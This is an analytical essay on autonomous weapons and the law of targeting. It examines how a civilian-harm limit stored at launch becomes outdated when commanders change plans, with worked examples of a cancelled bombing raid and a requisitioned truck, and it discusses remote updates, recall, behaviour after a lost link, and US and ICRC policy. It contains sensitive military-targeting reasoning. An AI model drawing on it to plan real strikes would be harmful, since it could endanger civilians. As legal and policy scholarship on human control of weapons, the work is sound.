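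Winter's test is also stricter than the law. It forbids a strike whenever the harm outweighs the gain, even slightly, while the law forbids only excessive harm. A state that adopted the test would therefore be making a new rule. Winter would probably not mind, since he sees coding these weapons as a chance to hold them to tougher standards than the law now demands.

Winter's precedent is a set of German guidelines for self-driving cars, which let manufacturers program a car to reduce the number of people injured. The guidelines don't extend this to choices between one life and another. The commission that wrote them concluded that general rules made in advance could not settle such choices, and wanted the car to hand control back to the driver. Winter replies that a weapon may have no time to hand over control, or no radio link. This explains why a weapon would need such a rule, but it doesn't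 show that anyone can write a good one.

Tomasz Zurek and colleagues have gone further than Winter and built a model, intended for software that advises commanders. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) describes the model, which gives numerical weights to several kinds of advantage and harm, includes probabilities, and compares the advantage with the harm. The advantages include gaining ground, disrupting the enemy's activities, diverting its resources and attention, lowering its forces' morale, and preserving the attacker's own forces.

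Lawyers disagree about some of these items. Schmitt and Thurnher, for instance, hold that the safety of the attacker's forces is not part of military advantage and matters only in choosing precautions. A program that counts it can permit more civilian deaths in a strike that protects a friendly platoon than their reading would allow. Whoever chooses the items therefore takes a side in this legal dispute, even before assigning any weights.

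### What coding forces a state to decide

A programmer has to settle all such disputes before anyone uses the software. Vestner, drawing on 2020 work by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, argues that armed forces that use AI for targeting will have to convert qualitative judgements into numbers. He expects predefined levels of statistical certainty to replace the standard of the reasonable commander acting in good faith.

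One of his examples concerns doubt about whether an object is a military target. A state might require 80 per cent certainty. If the software's estimates are accurate, up to one in five of the objects it approves could be civilian. Commanders may well act on similar odds today without stating them, but once the figure is written down, a lawyer or a parliament can ask why it is not higher, such as 95 per cent.

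Another of his examples shows how a threshold can leave out the number of people a precaution would save. A state might treat a precaution as unfeasible if it has less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm and would seriously hamper the operation. If one precaution has a 15 per cent chance of saving twenty people and another has a 25 per cent chance of saving one, the first would save three lives on average and the second a quarter of a life, but only the first falls below the threshold. A better program would multiply the chance by the number of people, but its developers would first have to notice the problem.

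Vestner accepts that coding could change what the law means in practice even if its words stay the same. Soldiers who are too badly wounded to defend themselves are protected from attack if they have stopped fighting, which depends partly on what they intend. He predicts that programmers will either ignore this intention or infer it from behaviour. Something similar could easily happen to military advantage. A program can count wrecked vehicles and measure ground gained, so programmers would tend to use those measures in place of a strike's contribution to a plan.

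Programmers would also have less research to draw on when estimating military advantage. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025) points out that academic writing often examines the harm but lacks a thorough analysis of the advantage. A formula written now would probably combine a fairly detailed estimate of harm with a crude score for advantage.

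In 2014 the lawyer Marco Sassòli suggested that autonomous weapons might oblige states to agree on how to calculate proportionality and which parameters should affect the result, which he saw as a benefit. The proportionality rule is the same for humans and machines, so states would find it hard to defend using an agreed formula for machines while leaving human attackers free to ignore it. Vestner thinks a separate body of targeting law for computers is possible but unlikely, because armies find it simpler to use the same definitions for both. He expects allies to share their methods and perhaps arrive at common standards.

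He also says this may not happen, because states benefit from vague rules and may refuse to agree on numbers. Even if they agreed, that would not make the numbers right. If thirty states adopted a limit of four civilians for an air-defence launcher, courts could more easily decide who had broken the rule, but the advantage of destroying a particular launcher would be no easier to judge.

### Circumstances that nobody listed

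All of these rules respond only to circumstances that someone anticipated and that the weapon can detect. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that a machine will probably be unable to account for every situation it might meet, but they point out that the same is true of a soldier surprised in combat.

The comparison leaves out a difference in how people and written rules fail. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), a roboticist told a meeting of government and independent experts that robots of the time performed well when their task was narrowly defined and their surroundings were programmed in, but adapted poorly to unexpected changes. Robots have improved a great deal since then, but better sensors and faster processors don't help with a circumstance the formula doesn't cover. A weapon that could go beyond its formula would no longer be following a rule that people had written.

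Suppose a tank is chained to the back of a recovery truck. A soldier who sees it can tell that it will not fight today, even if no order mentions recovery trucks. A weapon using the adjustments above would detect a moving tank, and if the road bent towards the front, it would raise the limit from one civilian to two. The staff could add an adjustment for recovery trucks once someone noticed the mistake.

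Other circumstances are easy to foresee but hard to detect. A tank without fuel is worth less to the enemy, and a staff officer could easily write an adjustment for that, but an overhead sensor can't measure how much fuel a tank has. The staff would have to leave fuel out of the rule or guess at it from something visible, such as how long the tank has stood still.

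## How military advantage changes after the rule is written

Much of what makes a target worth destroying is outside the target, unlike a tank's fuel, which is inside the tank even if a sensor can't detect it. If a general fifty kilometres away calls off an offensive, destroying the tanks, bridges and radars in its path may suddenly bring much less advantage, though they all look the same as before.

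The main legal objection to limits set in advance is based on the fact that military advantage changes. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that people would have to keep updating an autonomous weapon on military advantage, because otherwise it could not apply the proportionality rule or determine which objects are lawful targets.

### Sassòli's argument

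Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, is more hopeful about autonomous weapons than most of their critics. He writes that he has come across many violations of the law by people in real wars, and none by robots. A robot cannot hate or be afraid, and because it has no survival instinct, it can wait until the last moment before firing. He also thinks it is easier to ensure that an engineer in a peaceful workplace follows the law than to ensure that a soldier in battle does.

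Sassòli thinks that the law calls for an objective assessment of the facts, and he doesn't accept the common argument that targeting needs a subjective judgement that only people can make. Several military manuals call the decision subjective, but he asks whether they are describing an unfortunate reality or an ideal. He admits that manufacturers may never manage to model the endless variety of situations in war.

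Sassòli put his objection to a meeting of experts that the ICRC held in March 2014. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Applying the proportionality rule requires knowing the military advantage anticipated from a strike.
2. That advantage "constantly changes according to the plans of the commander" and with the operations of both sides.
3. A weapon searching for targets cannot observe those plans, or most of those operations.
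4. Even a perfectly programmed weapon therefore cannot apply the rule alone. People have to keep telling it about plans and operations.

The third step is only implicit in his talk, but the conclusion depends on it. If a weapon could infer the commander's current plan from its sensor data on the battlefield, nobody would need to supply the plan.

Sassòli considers the risk to civilians, the other half of the comparison, easier to assess. He can imagine a robot sensing the information it needs to estimate that risk, and even evaluating it if states adopt objective formulas. This seems right, at least for the immediate danger from a blast, because the people at risk are near the target.

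The objection would still hold for a perfect formula for military advantage, because the formula would rely on old information. It applies equally to a civilian-harm limit chosen by people, because however carefully they chose it, they could use only what they knew before the weapon was activated.

Sassòli limits the objection in two ways. It doesn't apply where the attacker expects no effect on civilians, or a clearly negligible one. It also concerns weapons that stay fully autonomous for considerable periods, so it hardly affects a ship's gun that fires for a few seconds at an incoming missile.

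The length of the period matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that events elsewhere will change what a target is worth. For a weapon that strikes *T* hours after activation, the chance that its limit is out of date is 1 − 0.95^*T*:

| Time from activation to strike | Chance that the limit is out of date |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2% |
| 2 hours | 10% |
| 12 hours | 46% |
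| 24 hours | 71% |

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real plans change in bursts rather than at a steady rate. But the same weapon with the same limit could be fairly safe on a short flight and unreliable on a long one.

Zając's "expiry dates" are a partial answer. They work best when the staff can predict how long a judgement will last, which they cannot do when it depends on an offensive that a general might cancel at any moment.

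### Plans, fortunes, positions and earlier strikes

The value of destroying something depends on what the attacker plans to do next. Suppose an army is defending a river and wants to destroy a bridge so that the enemy can't cross. Overnight, its general decides to attack across the river instead. The army now needs the bridge, so destroying it would be a setback. The bridge and the enemy troops around it are the same as the day before, so a weapon whose sensors observe only them can't detect the change in plan.

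The military advantage of destroying a target also depends on how the war is going. Destroying the command post in Schmitt and Thurnher's example, where a strike would kill five civilians, gives more advantage early in the war than when the enemy is nearly beaten. Early on, the officers inside are directing an army that can carry out their orders. Towards the end, many units may have stopped receiving or obeying orders, so losing the post disrupts the enemy much less. Destroying it could even prolong the war if those officers are the ones who could order a surrender.

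The military advantage of destroying a headquarters can change while the building and the number of civilians beside it stay the same. A weapon might detect fewer radio transmissions as the headquarters becomes less important, but headquarters also transmit less when they are hiding. An army's position usually worsens over days or weeks, so a staff that revised the weapon's limits every few days would catch most of these changes. It would be harder to keep up with a sudden collapse or ceasefire.

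A weapon is most likely to detect changes in the target's position or use, because sensors can pick up gunfire, speed and direction. It is much harder to sense what the enemy intends to do with an object. For example, a bridge looks the same whether or not an enemy column will cross it tonight. The ICRC considers the clues to such intentions too varied and dependent on context to be captured in a standard target profile.

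Earlier strikes can also reduce the advantage of later ones. Suppose an army wants to delay a supply train for a day and sends three weapons to cut a railway line at different places. One cut is enough, so after the first weapon succeeds, the other two strikes add very little. But the track below those two weapons is still intact, and their limits are unchanged. A weapon can count its own hits, and several weapons with a working radio link could count each other's, but these counts wouldn't show whether the hits had achieved the aim. The enemy may have moved the supplies onto trucks, in which case none of the cuts gives much advantage.

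| What changes | What a weapon might sense | What it cannot sense |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's plan | Nothing | That a commander has cancelled, delayed or redirected an operation |
| The stage of the war | Less movement or radio traffic near the target | How close the enemy is to defeat |
| The target's position or use | Direction, speed, gunfire | What the enemy intends to do with it |
| The results of earlier strikes | Its own hits and nearby wreckage | Whether strikes elsewhere have achieved the aim |

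Programmed adjustments, such as a higher limit for a tank heading towards the front, can respond only to what the weapon's sensors can detect. Better sensors would detect more, but they wouldn't reveal the attacker's own plans.

At the ICRC meeting, Sassòli also discussed the duty to stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful. He concluded that an autonomous weapon must be as good as a human at perceiving changes in its environment. A weapon could meet that standard and still miss a change of plan, because the plan is not part of its environment.

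A soldier who has lost radio contact would also miss the change at first. But the soldier probably knows what the attack was for. If the friendly aircraft never appear, or the guns due to fire at dawn stay silent, the soldier can guess that something has gone wrong and wait. A programmer could store a few such signs in a weapon, but only for operations described to it in advance.

### Judging an attack as a whole

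When several strikes serve one purpose, each strike's value depends on the others. Lawyers disagree about how far an attacker may take this into account. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, emphasise that military advantage means the advantage of the attack "as a whole" and not only of its separate parts.

Under this view, an attacker could stretch the "whole" to cover the entire campaign, and then justify almost any strike by its contribution to victory. The ICRC responds that even an attack considered as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. It would let the attacker consider several strikes by an autonomous weapon together only if they are suitably related, for instance because they are all meant to destroy one composite target. Otherwise, the attacker has to assess the advantage of each strike separately.

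The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons sent against radars as part of a larger air attack on the enemy's air-defence system. When the attacker assesses each expected strike, it may consider what destroying that radar contributes to the whole attack.

Suppose three radars cover a corridor that bombers need to fly through, and the bombers can get through only if all three are destroyed. The staff decide that opening the corridor would justify six civilian deaths, so they store a limit of two deaths for each radar. If they judged each strike in isolation, the limits would be much lower, because destroying one radar would not open the corridor.

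Suppose the weapon sent against the second radar crashes and there is no time to send another. The corridor will stay closed whatever happens to the third radar, so a limit of two is now too high for an attack on it. But the third weapon is sixty kilometres from the crash and still has a limit of two.

The opposite problem arises if the first two strikes succeed, because destroying the third radar would then open the corridor on its own. A staff that considered only this last strike might raise its limit to six civilian deaths. If the first two strikes had killed two civilians each, the total could reach ten, although the staff had judged that opening the corridor justified no more than six. An attacker who counts the advantage of the whole attack should therefore count all of its harm.

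Once the bombers have flown home, a loitering weapon no longer helps them by striking another radar, and the staff would have to justify that strike separately. A timer could lower the limit at the raid's planned end, but the timing would be wrong if the raid ended early or ran late.

The broader view of advantage can let an attacker accept more civilian harm in each strike, but it also makes the right limit on that harm depend on events the weapon cannot detect. If an attacker judged each radar strike in isolation, the limit would be lower, but a crash sixty kilometres away would not make it outdated.

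### Target lists and strategy

Somebody first has to decide which radars matter to the raid. Roff (2014) argues in *The Strategic Robot Problem* that the debate about autonomous weapons has neglected this work. Much of the debate is about whether a machine could avoid attacking civilians, while Roff examines how armed forces use military doctrine and a formal targeting process to choose targets.

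Roff argues that drawing up a list of targets is an inherently strategic task. An enemy country may contain thousands of objects that an army could lawfully attack, and the choice among them depends on how the army hopes to win. If commanders handed that choice to a machine, she argues, they would undermine the existing command structure and make human involvement redundant. She calls this the Strategic Robot Problem and thinks it gives both practical and moral reasons for caution.

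NATO's targeting process supports her description of the task. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that NATO staff start with a pool of candidates and narrow it in stages until someone approves particular targets for attack. Planned targets go through six phases. Under NATO doctrine, the purpose of the process is to create effects that serve the commander's objectives.

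But Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, also gives a reason to doubt that Roff's argument applies to most autonomous weapons. The usual assumption is that people choose a category of target, such as a type of vehicle, and the weapon looks for members of that category rather than drawing up its own list of targets. Sari expects autonomous weapons to keep to tasks near the end of the targeting process for the foreseeable future, because they carry far less computing capacity than a headquarters has. Under a scheme like Schmitt and Thurnher's, people would make the strategic choice and the weapon would apply it.

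This answers Roff's worry about who draws up the list, but it doesn't keep the list current. When a plan changes, staff officers can cross off the targets that no longer matter, while a weapon already in the air still uses the old list.

The weapon may also have to make a small strategic choice that nobody made in advance. Suppose it has one warhead and finds two radars of the same type, only one of which covers the bombers' corridor. Both match the profile and have the same limit. If the weapon strikes whichever it finds first, it may destroy the radar that doesn't cover the corridor and leave the other working.

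Human staffs can also lose sight of strategy. SLDinfo's *The Strategic Shift and Dynamic Targeting* (2020) quotes military guidance on dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the normal planning process. According to the guidance, people caught up in the daily routine can forget what the commander wants to achieve, and their work can then become "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". In the guidance, this is a lapse that staff can correct by going back to the commander's objectives. An autonomous weapon that has lost contact cannot do this, because it has only the targets and limits that people derived from those objectives earlier.

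### A radar and a cancelled raid

Suppose a commander launches a weapon at 06:00 to search for an enemy radar. Bombers are due to attack at 08:00, and the radar would help the enemy shoot them down, so the staff set a limit of two expected civilian deaths. Without the raid, the staff would not accept any civilian deaths, because destroying a radar that the enemy could replace within a day would achieve little.

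| Time | Event | Stored limit | Limit the staff would now choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | The commander launches the weapon | 2 | 2 |
| 07:00 | The commander cancels the raid | 2 | 0 |
| 07:30 | The weapon finds the radar, with one expected civilian death | 2 | 0 |

At 07:30 the weapon compares the one expected civilian death with the two its rule allows, and strikes. It has correctly identified the radar and estimated the civilian harm, and nothing it can sense has changed since launch. The strike kills the civilian, although the bombers it was meant to protect are still on the ground.

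An out-of-date limit does not always lead to a wrong decision. If *L* is the stored limit, *L′* is the limit that well-informed staff would now choose, and *H* is the expected civilian harm, there are two ways to go wrong:

- if *L′ < H ≤ L*, the weapon strikes when it should hold fire;
- if *L < H ≤ L′*, the weapon holds fire when it could lawfully strike.

The old limit matters only when the expected harm falls between the two figures. The weapon would correctly have held fire anyway with three civilians beside the radar, and the proportionality rule would not have prevented the strike if there had been none nearby.

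Whether the commander has broken the law depends on what they knew and what they could do about it. The estimate at 06:00 was reasonable, and the ICRC dates the attack from activation. But the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after that, and from 07:00 the commander knows that the reason for accepting two deaths has gone. Failing to recall the weapon if recall is possible would look like a clear breach. If jamming has cut the radio link, recall isn't feasible, and the commander would have to defend the decision to launch a weapon that might be impossible to recall, in support of a raid that might not happen.

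The ICRC would judge that decision strictly. It expects users to account, at activation, for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes before the strike. Bad weather alone can stop a raid, so a cancellation is easy to foresee. To be safe in every foreseeable case, the limit would have to be zero, the lower of the two figures. That would protect the civilian if the commander cancelled the raid, but it would also prevent the weapon from attacking the radar whenever a civilian was at risk, even if the raid went ahead.

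The staff might compromise by averaging the limits. If there is a one-in-four chance of cancellation, the average limit is 1.5, and the weapon still strikes. Averaging made some sense when nobody could tell wrecks from working tanks, but here the commander finds out which case applies half an hour before the strike.

Sari cites a 2021 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that treats three legal questions as open: how far in advance people may make the assessments the law requires, how long an assessment stays valid after activation, and whether someone has to keep it current. Until states settle these questions, two careful lawyers could disagree about whether the 06:00 judgement still covered a strike at 07:30.

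In the reverse case, no raid is planned at 06:00, so the commander launches the weapon with a limit of zero expected civilian deaths. At 07:00 new intelligence arrives and the commander orders a raid for 08:00. At 07:30 the weapon finds the radar but holds fire because the strike would be expected to kill one civilian. The radar keeps working, so the commander has to call off the raid or send the bombers through anyway, perhaps losing some of them.

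There is good reason to prefer low limits when plans may change. A limit that is too high may lead to an unlawful strike. If it is too low, the attacker misses an opportunity, but the law does not oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Low limits do not always benefit civilians, however. If a low limit prevents a strike on a radar and the army shells it with less accurate artillery instead, more civilians could die.

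Zając's price tags err on the low side because they leave out any advantage that a particular plan adds. The radar would have had a limit of zero from the start, so cancelling the raid would have made no difference, but the attacker would also have had to give up the strike even if the raid had gone ahead. That may be acceptable for tanks in a war of attrition, but it is less useful for a radar that matters mainly because of the eight o'clock raid.

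Low limits on civilian harm also fail if the military advantage disappears. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that any strike that harms civilians and brings no military advantage breaks the proportionality rule.

### Objects that stop being lawful targets

Even a limit of zero expected civilian harm would allow some unlawful strikes. An object is no longer a lawful target once destroying it offers no definite military advantage, even if nobody would be hurt. But if there are no civilians or civilian property nearby, the expected harm is zero, so the weapon strikes under any limit.

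Suppose the enemy requisitions a haulage firm's trucks to carry shells, and an army sends a weapon to destroy them. At noon the enemy gives the trucks back, and they become civilian objects again. An hour later the weapon finds one parked in an empty field, estimates no civilian harm, and strikes. It doesn't count the loss of the truck as civilian harm because its program still treats the truck as the target.

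In that case the enemy changed how it used the truck, but the attacker's own decisions can also change the military advantage. An attacker may decide to capture and cross a bridge that the enemy is still using to move supplies. The bridge still meets the first half of the legal definition because it makes an effective contribution to military action. But if the attacker now needs it intact, destroying it offers no definite advantage, so it fails the second half. A weapon's sensors would detect supplies crossing the bridge as before.

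Sassòli's exception for strikes with negligible effects on civilians doesn't help here because it applies only to the proportionality rule. This is presumably why he also asks for updates on what counts as a military objective.

The ICRC considers it impermissible to classify whole groups of objects as military objectives in advance, except to some extent those that are military by nature. When there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, Additional Protocol I presumes that it is civilian. A report that soldiers were using a truck this morning may remove that doubt at 09:00 but leave plenty of it by 15:00. The target profile would stay the same unless somebody had programmed it to expire.

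The ICRC and Sari disagree about when an attacker must verify that the target is a military objective. The ICRC expects users of an autonomous weapon to do this at activation. Sari argues that they can't complete the check then, because the duty concerns the particular object attacked, and nobody knows which object that will be until the weapon finds it. He adds that the proportionality assessment must come after verification, since it applies only to attacks on military objectives. If he is right, users can't finish that assessment at activation either, and a limit stored at 06:00 is at most a provisional judgement.

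Military hardware rarely stops being a lawful target, though it can, for instance if a tank is so badly damaged that neither side could use it again. This stability is one reason the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. That restriction would largely deal with cases like the returned truck. It would do less about the cancelled raid, where the radar was still a lawful target at 07:30 but destroying it no longer justified a civilian's death. The ICRC also recognises that the advantage of destroying identical objects varies with the wider military situation.

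## Human updates while the weapon is operating

When the commander cancels the bombing raid at 07:00, the obvious remedy is to update the weapon. Sassòli argued that people would have to keep updating an autonomous weapon about plans and operations. The update may be a single number sent by radio, but several people have work to do before anyone can send it.

### From a changed plan to a changed limit

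In the radar example, the staff accepted two expected civilian deaths only because bombers were due at 08:00. An update might go like this, with invented times:

| Time | Step | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | The commander cancels the raid | The order goes only to the bomber crews |
| 07:12 | An officer sees that the radar's limit depended on the raid | Nobody recorded why the limit was two |
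| 07:20 | Someone with authority approves a limit of zero | The commander or the lawyer is busy elsewhere |
| 07:23 | The staff send the new limit | Jamming blocks it, or it goes to the wrong weapon |
| 07:26 | The weapon confirms the change | The confirmation gets lost |

The update arrives four minutes before the weapon finds the radar at 07:30. If it had found the radar at 07:15, the weapon would have used the old limit, even though nobody had been especially slow or careless.

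The step at 07:12 is probably the easiest to miss. People cancelling a raid are thinking about aircraft and crews, and a stored limit of two doesn't show that it depended on the raid. The staff would need to record the reason for each limit, so that cancelling the raid brings up every limit that relied on it. Even a good record doesn't help when the advantage fades gradually, for example as an enemy army collapses over a week, because no single order prompts anyone to check the limits. The staff would have to catch those changes by reviewing the limits at regular intervals.

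Approval may also be slower when the limit needs to be lowered. An officer who wants a higher limit usually has a target in mind and will press for an answer, while few people on the staff have a similar reason to press for a lower one. An army could let any duty officer lower a limit or suspend an attack at once, and require the commander's approval only to raise a limit.

Each update message should give the new limit, not the size of the change, because staff will send it several times on a poor link. If the limit is three and the weapon receives "subtract one" three times, the limit will end up at zero instead of two. Messages also need serial numbers, or an old one that arrives late could overwrite a newer one. The weapon also has to check who sent them. The ICRC lists hacking and spoofing among the dangers of autonomous weapons, and an enemy who could forge updates could protect its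 tanks by setting every limit to zero.

Updates could still make a large difference. With the earlier invented figure of a 5 per cent chance each hour that events change a target's worth, a limit that nobody updates has a 71 per cent chance of being out of date after 24 hours. If every change reached the weapon within 26 minutes, the chance at any moment would be about 2 per cent. If the staff missed one change in ten and never caught the omission, the chance would rise to about 13 per cent by the end of the day. Halving the delay would barely reduce that figure, but halving the number of missed changes would bring it down to 8 per cent. An army with limited resources should therefore improve how it notices changes before it works on faster radios.

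### Changing the limit or cancelling the attack

Staff who set the limit shortly before launch don't need a radio link, but they can't account for later events. Changing the limit remotely lets them respond to those events, provided the message arrives. Cancelling the attack also requires a link, but the command is short and nobody has to choose a new limit.

Lowering the limit to zero does not cancel the attack. After the raid is called off, the weapon could still destroy the radar if no civilians were nearby, which would be lawful as long as the strike still offered a definite military advantage. But a limit of zero would not protect the haulage truck that the enemy has returned to its owner, so the staff would have to cancel the attack or remove trucks from the weapon's targets.

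Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once they learn that the target is unlawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If the problem is excessive harm, lowering the weapon's limit on civilian harm can be enough, since the weapon will then hold fire where the harm would now be excessive. Attackers have no matching duty to raise the limit when a target becomes more valuable.

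How long the duty to cancel an attack lasts depends on when the attack begins. The ICRC's view is that it begins at activation, so the duty covers the whole time the weapon is searching. If the attack began only when the weapon selected a target, the duty might cover just the last few seconds, when nobody could do much to stop it.

The ICRC chose activation because people can make the legal assessments only before that point. This reasoning fits a weapon that has lost contact better than one that people can still reach, since a staff with a working link can make a fresh assessment at 07:20. A weapon that can receive updates is still autonomous, because it would have struck without hearing from the staff.

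The ICRC, however, considers the first assessment and advance instructions insufficient by themselves. Attackers must do what is feasible, meaning what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. A commander who has a working link but stops following events would struggle to meet that standard.

Feasibility also depends on earlier choices. If a manufacturer leaves out the radio receiver to save weight, nobody can recall the weapon after launch. But the protocol also requires feasible precautions in choosing weapons, so a commander who has a recallable weapon available needs a good reason to use one that can't be recalled.

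### When the link fails

Schmitt and Thurnher warned in 2013 that jamming and cyber-attack could cut unmanned weapons off from their operators, and that both were improving rapidly. An army may also impose radio silence itself, because transmissions can give away a weapon's position. A silent weapon can often still receive messages, but the staff won't know whether an update has arrived.

Someone therefore has to decide before launch what the weapon will do if it receives no updates. It could keep using the old limit, which preserves the weapon's full military value but leaves civilians at risk if the plan has changed. It could stop attacking, but then the enemy could protect its tanks with a jammer. It could return to base, if it has enough fuel and can land. Many loitering munitions can't land safely, so their designers would have to provide another way to end the flight, such as a crash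 in an empty area.

As a compromise, the weapon could keep searching but with a lower limit. Zając suggests "sliding autonomy", where the same aircraft might have a pilot or a remote operator for some missions and switch to autonomy where there are no civilians. An army could apply the same idea to lost contact. Suppose the radar's limit is two while the link works and drops to zero after twenty minutes without a message. If jamming starts at 06:50, the limit is zero by the time the weapon finds the radar at 07:30, so the weapon doesn't attack and the civilian beside the radar survives. If the raid was still going ahead, the bombers have to face the radar. But the enemy gains less from jamming than it would if the weapon stopped altogether, because the weapon can still attack radars with no civilians nearby.

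The staff would send a renewal every twenty minutes, and the limit would lapse without one. When a plan changed, they would only have to stop sending renewals, so jamming could no longer keep an old limit in force. But their computers could easily send the renewals automatically, and would then keep renewing a limit that nobody had reviewed. The arrangement protects civilians from a change of plan only if a person checks that the reason for the limit still holds.

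### Why not control the weapon remotely?

Zając challenges the reliance on updates by asking why a person doesn't just control the weapon if the force can communicate with it.

He answers that limited bandwidth or enemy interference may leave a link that can carry only small packets of data. Such a link could not carry the continuous video needed to fly a drone by camera, but it could carry a new limit, which is a single number. The weapon could also send its own estimate of civilian harm to a commander, who would judge whether the strike was proportionate and send back an instruction. The commander would know the current plan, which solves the problem of the cancelled raid. But a message reading "radar, one expected death" would not show the commander what the weapon had overlooked, such as a bus behind the building.

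Schmitt and Thurnher give two other reasons for moving away from remote control. The first is that it takes a lot of people. They cite an estimate of at least 55 for a single Predator drone. But a small staff could send the same new limit to dozens of autonomous weapons. The second reason is that Schmitt and Thurnher expect future combat to be too fast for human operators.

Delay is less of a problem for updates than for remote control. Two tanks may fight for only a few seconds, but a general's plans usually change over hours, so an update that takes 26 minutes can still be useful.

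Jamming is a more serious difficulty, and it seems to be the main weakness of updates as a remedy. Zając gives communications problems as one of the two main reasons for using autonomous weapons, the other being the pace of the fighting. If an army uses these weapons mainly where it cannot keep a link open, updates will be least reliable where it most needs them.

An army could prepare for a lost link by storing more of its plan in the weapon. The program might set the limit at two if friendly bombers have taken off by 07:15, and zero otherwise, provided the weapon could detect them. But weapons crash, and a stored raid time would be valuable to an enemy who recovered it from the wreckage at 07:20. Even the limits alone might suggest the bombers' route if they were higher for radars along one corridor than for radars of the same type elsewhere.

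Encryption or a memory that erases itself in a crash would reduce this risk. The staff could also store only the limits and their expiry times on the weapon, and keep the reasons at headquarters. The enemy would learn less from a captured weapon, but the weapon would then depend on headquarters to detect when a reason no longer applied.

### The pilot out of contact

Zając accepts that a weapon nobody can reach may carry out a disproportionate strike on old instructions. He argues that this is no different from a pilot or submariner losing contact and acting on obsolete orders, and "no more criminal". He says the same about an enemy surrender. If the commander doesn't know the enemy is about to surrender, nobody can be expected to act on it. If the commander finds out but can't reach the weapon, it is like a soldier who never got the news.

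The comparison is persuasive about blame. We don't usually call soldiers criminals for following orders that were reasonable when they received them if they couldn't have known the orders were out of date. But a pilot who was told about the raid and sees no bombers at 08:00 can suspect that it has been cancelled.

People also misread evidence. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. His radios worked and he had air support overhead. Ramos still argues that people should make the lethal decisions in close ground combat, with AI helping to point out contradictions. He was wrong about where the enemy was, not about what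 a target was worth, but his mistake is still a reason not to assume that a pilot would have worked out that the raid was off.

The number of weapons also matters. Suppose forty pilots and forty autonomous weapons all lose contact while following the same outdated orders, and each pilot has a separate one-in-four chance of realising that something has changed. About ten pilots would hold fire, but all forty weapons would strike whenever the expected harm was within the old limit.

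Zając's example of the submariner also partly weakens his argument. Navies know that submarines will be out of contact, so they can write orders for that situation before a submarine leaves port. A commander who launches autonomous weapons into heavy jamming can also foresee losing contact. That gives the commander a reason to choose a safer default or a lower limit before launch, and it makes the loss of contact a much weaker excuse afterwards.

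The people who sent a pilot may be to blame even if the pilot is not. An autonomous weapon has no pilot, so any judgement about blame has to concern the people who programmed it, launched it or failed to contact it.

### Dynamic diligence and the American rules

Peter Margulies, an American law professor, has proposed a standard of "dynamic diligence" for those people. It builds on command responsibility, the doctrine that commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to act. Under Margulies's standard, commanders would keep reviewing how an autonomous weapon performs and how people work with it, and would adjust its operating limits, including those on time, distance and expected civilian harm.

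Under this standard, the commander in the radar example would have to set the limit properly at 06:00 and then keep it current. That's sensible, but it doesn't settle how often the commander has to check. A daily review might be diligent for tanks in a static war of attrition but far too slow for a raid planned that morning. Diligence after launch also can't do much if nobody can reach the weapon.

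The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". The ICRC records that 70 states used similarly open language at the United Nations in 2022, calling for "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" by humans.

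The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get new input from an operator before continuing.

This works well for a weapon that runs out of time or drifts out of its area, since it can measure both, but less well for the cancelled raid. At 07:30 the weapon is still inside its area and its permitted time. The commander's intentions have changed, but the weapon has only the old ones stored, so nothing triggers it to stop or request new input.

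The strike would probably still count as an "unintended engagement" under the directive, a term that includes civilian harm beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. The directive lists jamming, degraded communications and human error among the possible causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It therefore covers the problem in general terms, but does not specifically require anyone to keep a judgement of military advantage up to date.

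The department's rules on reprogramming are mainly about fixing faults. Before it fields a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that people can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Changes to the system after its initial operational testing need further testing. An army that wants to change a civilian-harm limit within minutes would therefore do better to build the limit as an adjustable setting and test the whole range of values beforehand.

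These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive. A week later the US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the update was still pending in late July, so the 2023 text was still in force.

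Congress may put some of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate defence bill would require human judgement without defining what that involves. The bill would also require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. These reports could be useful if they recorded whether a weapon had struck under an out-of-date limit, because there is little public evidence of how often that happens.

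### Who answers for an out-of-date limit

The ICRC insists that humans always decide whether to launch an autonomous weapon and remain accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. Who should answer for the strike at 07:30 depends on why the limit was out of date.

Programmers should answer for faults in the software, for example if the weapon confirms a new limit of zero but keeps using the old limit of two. They are much less responsible if the staff chose a limit that became too high when a general changed the plan. They may share the blame if they told the army that the weapon would hold fire after losing contact and it didn't.

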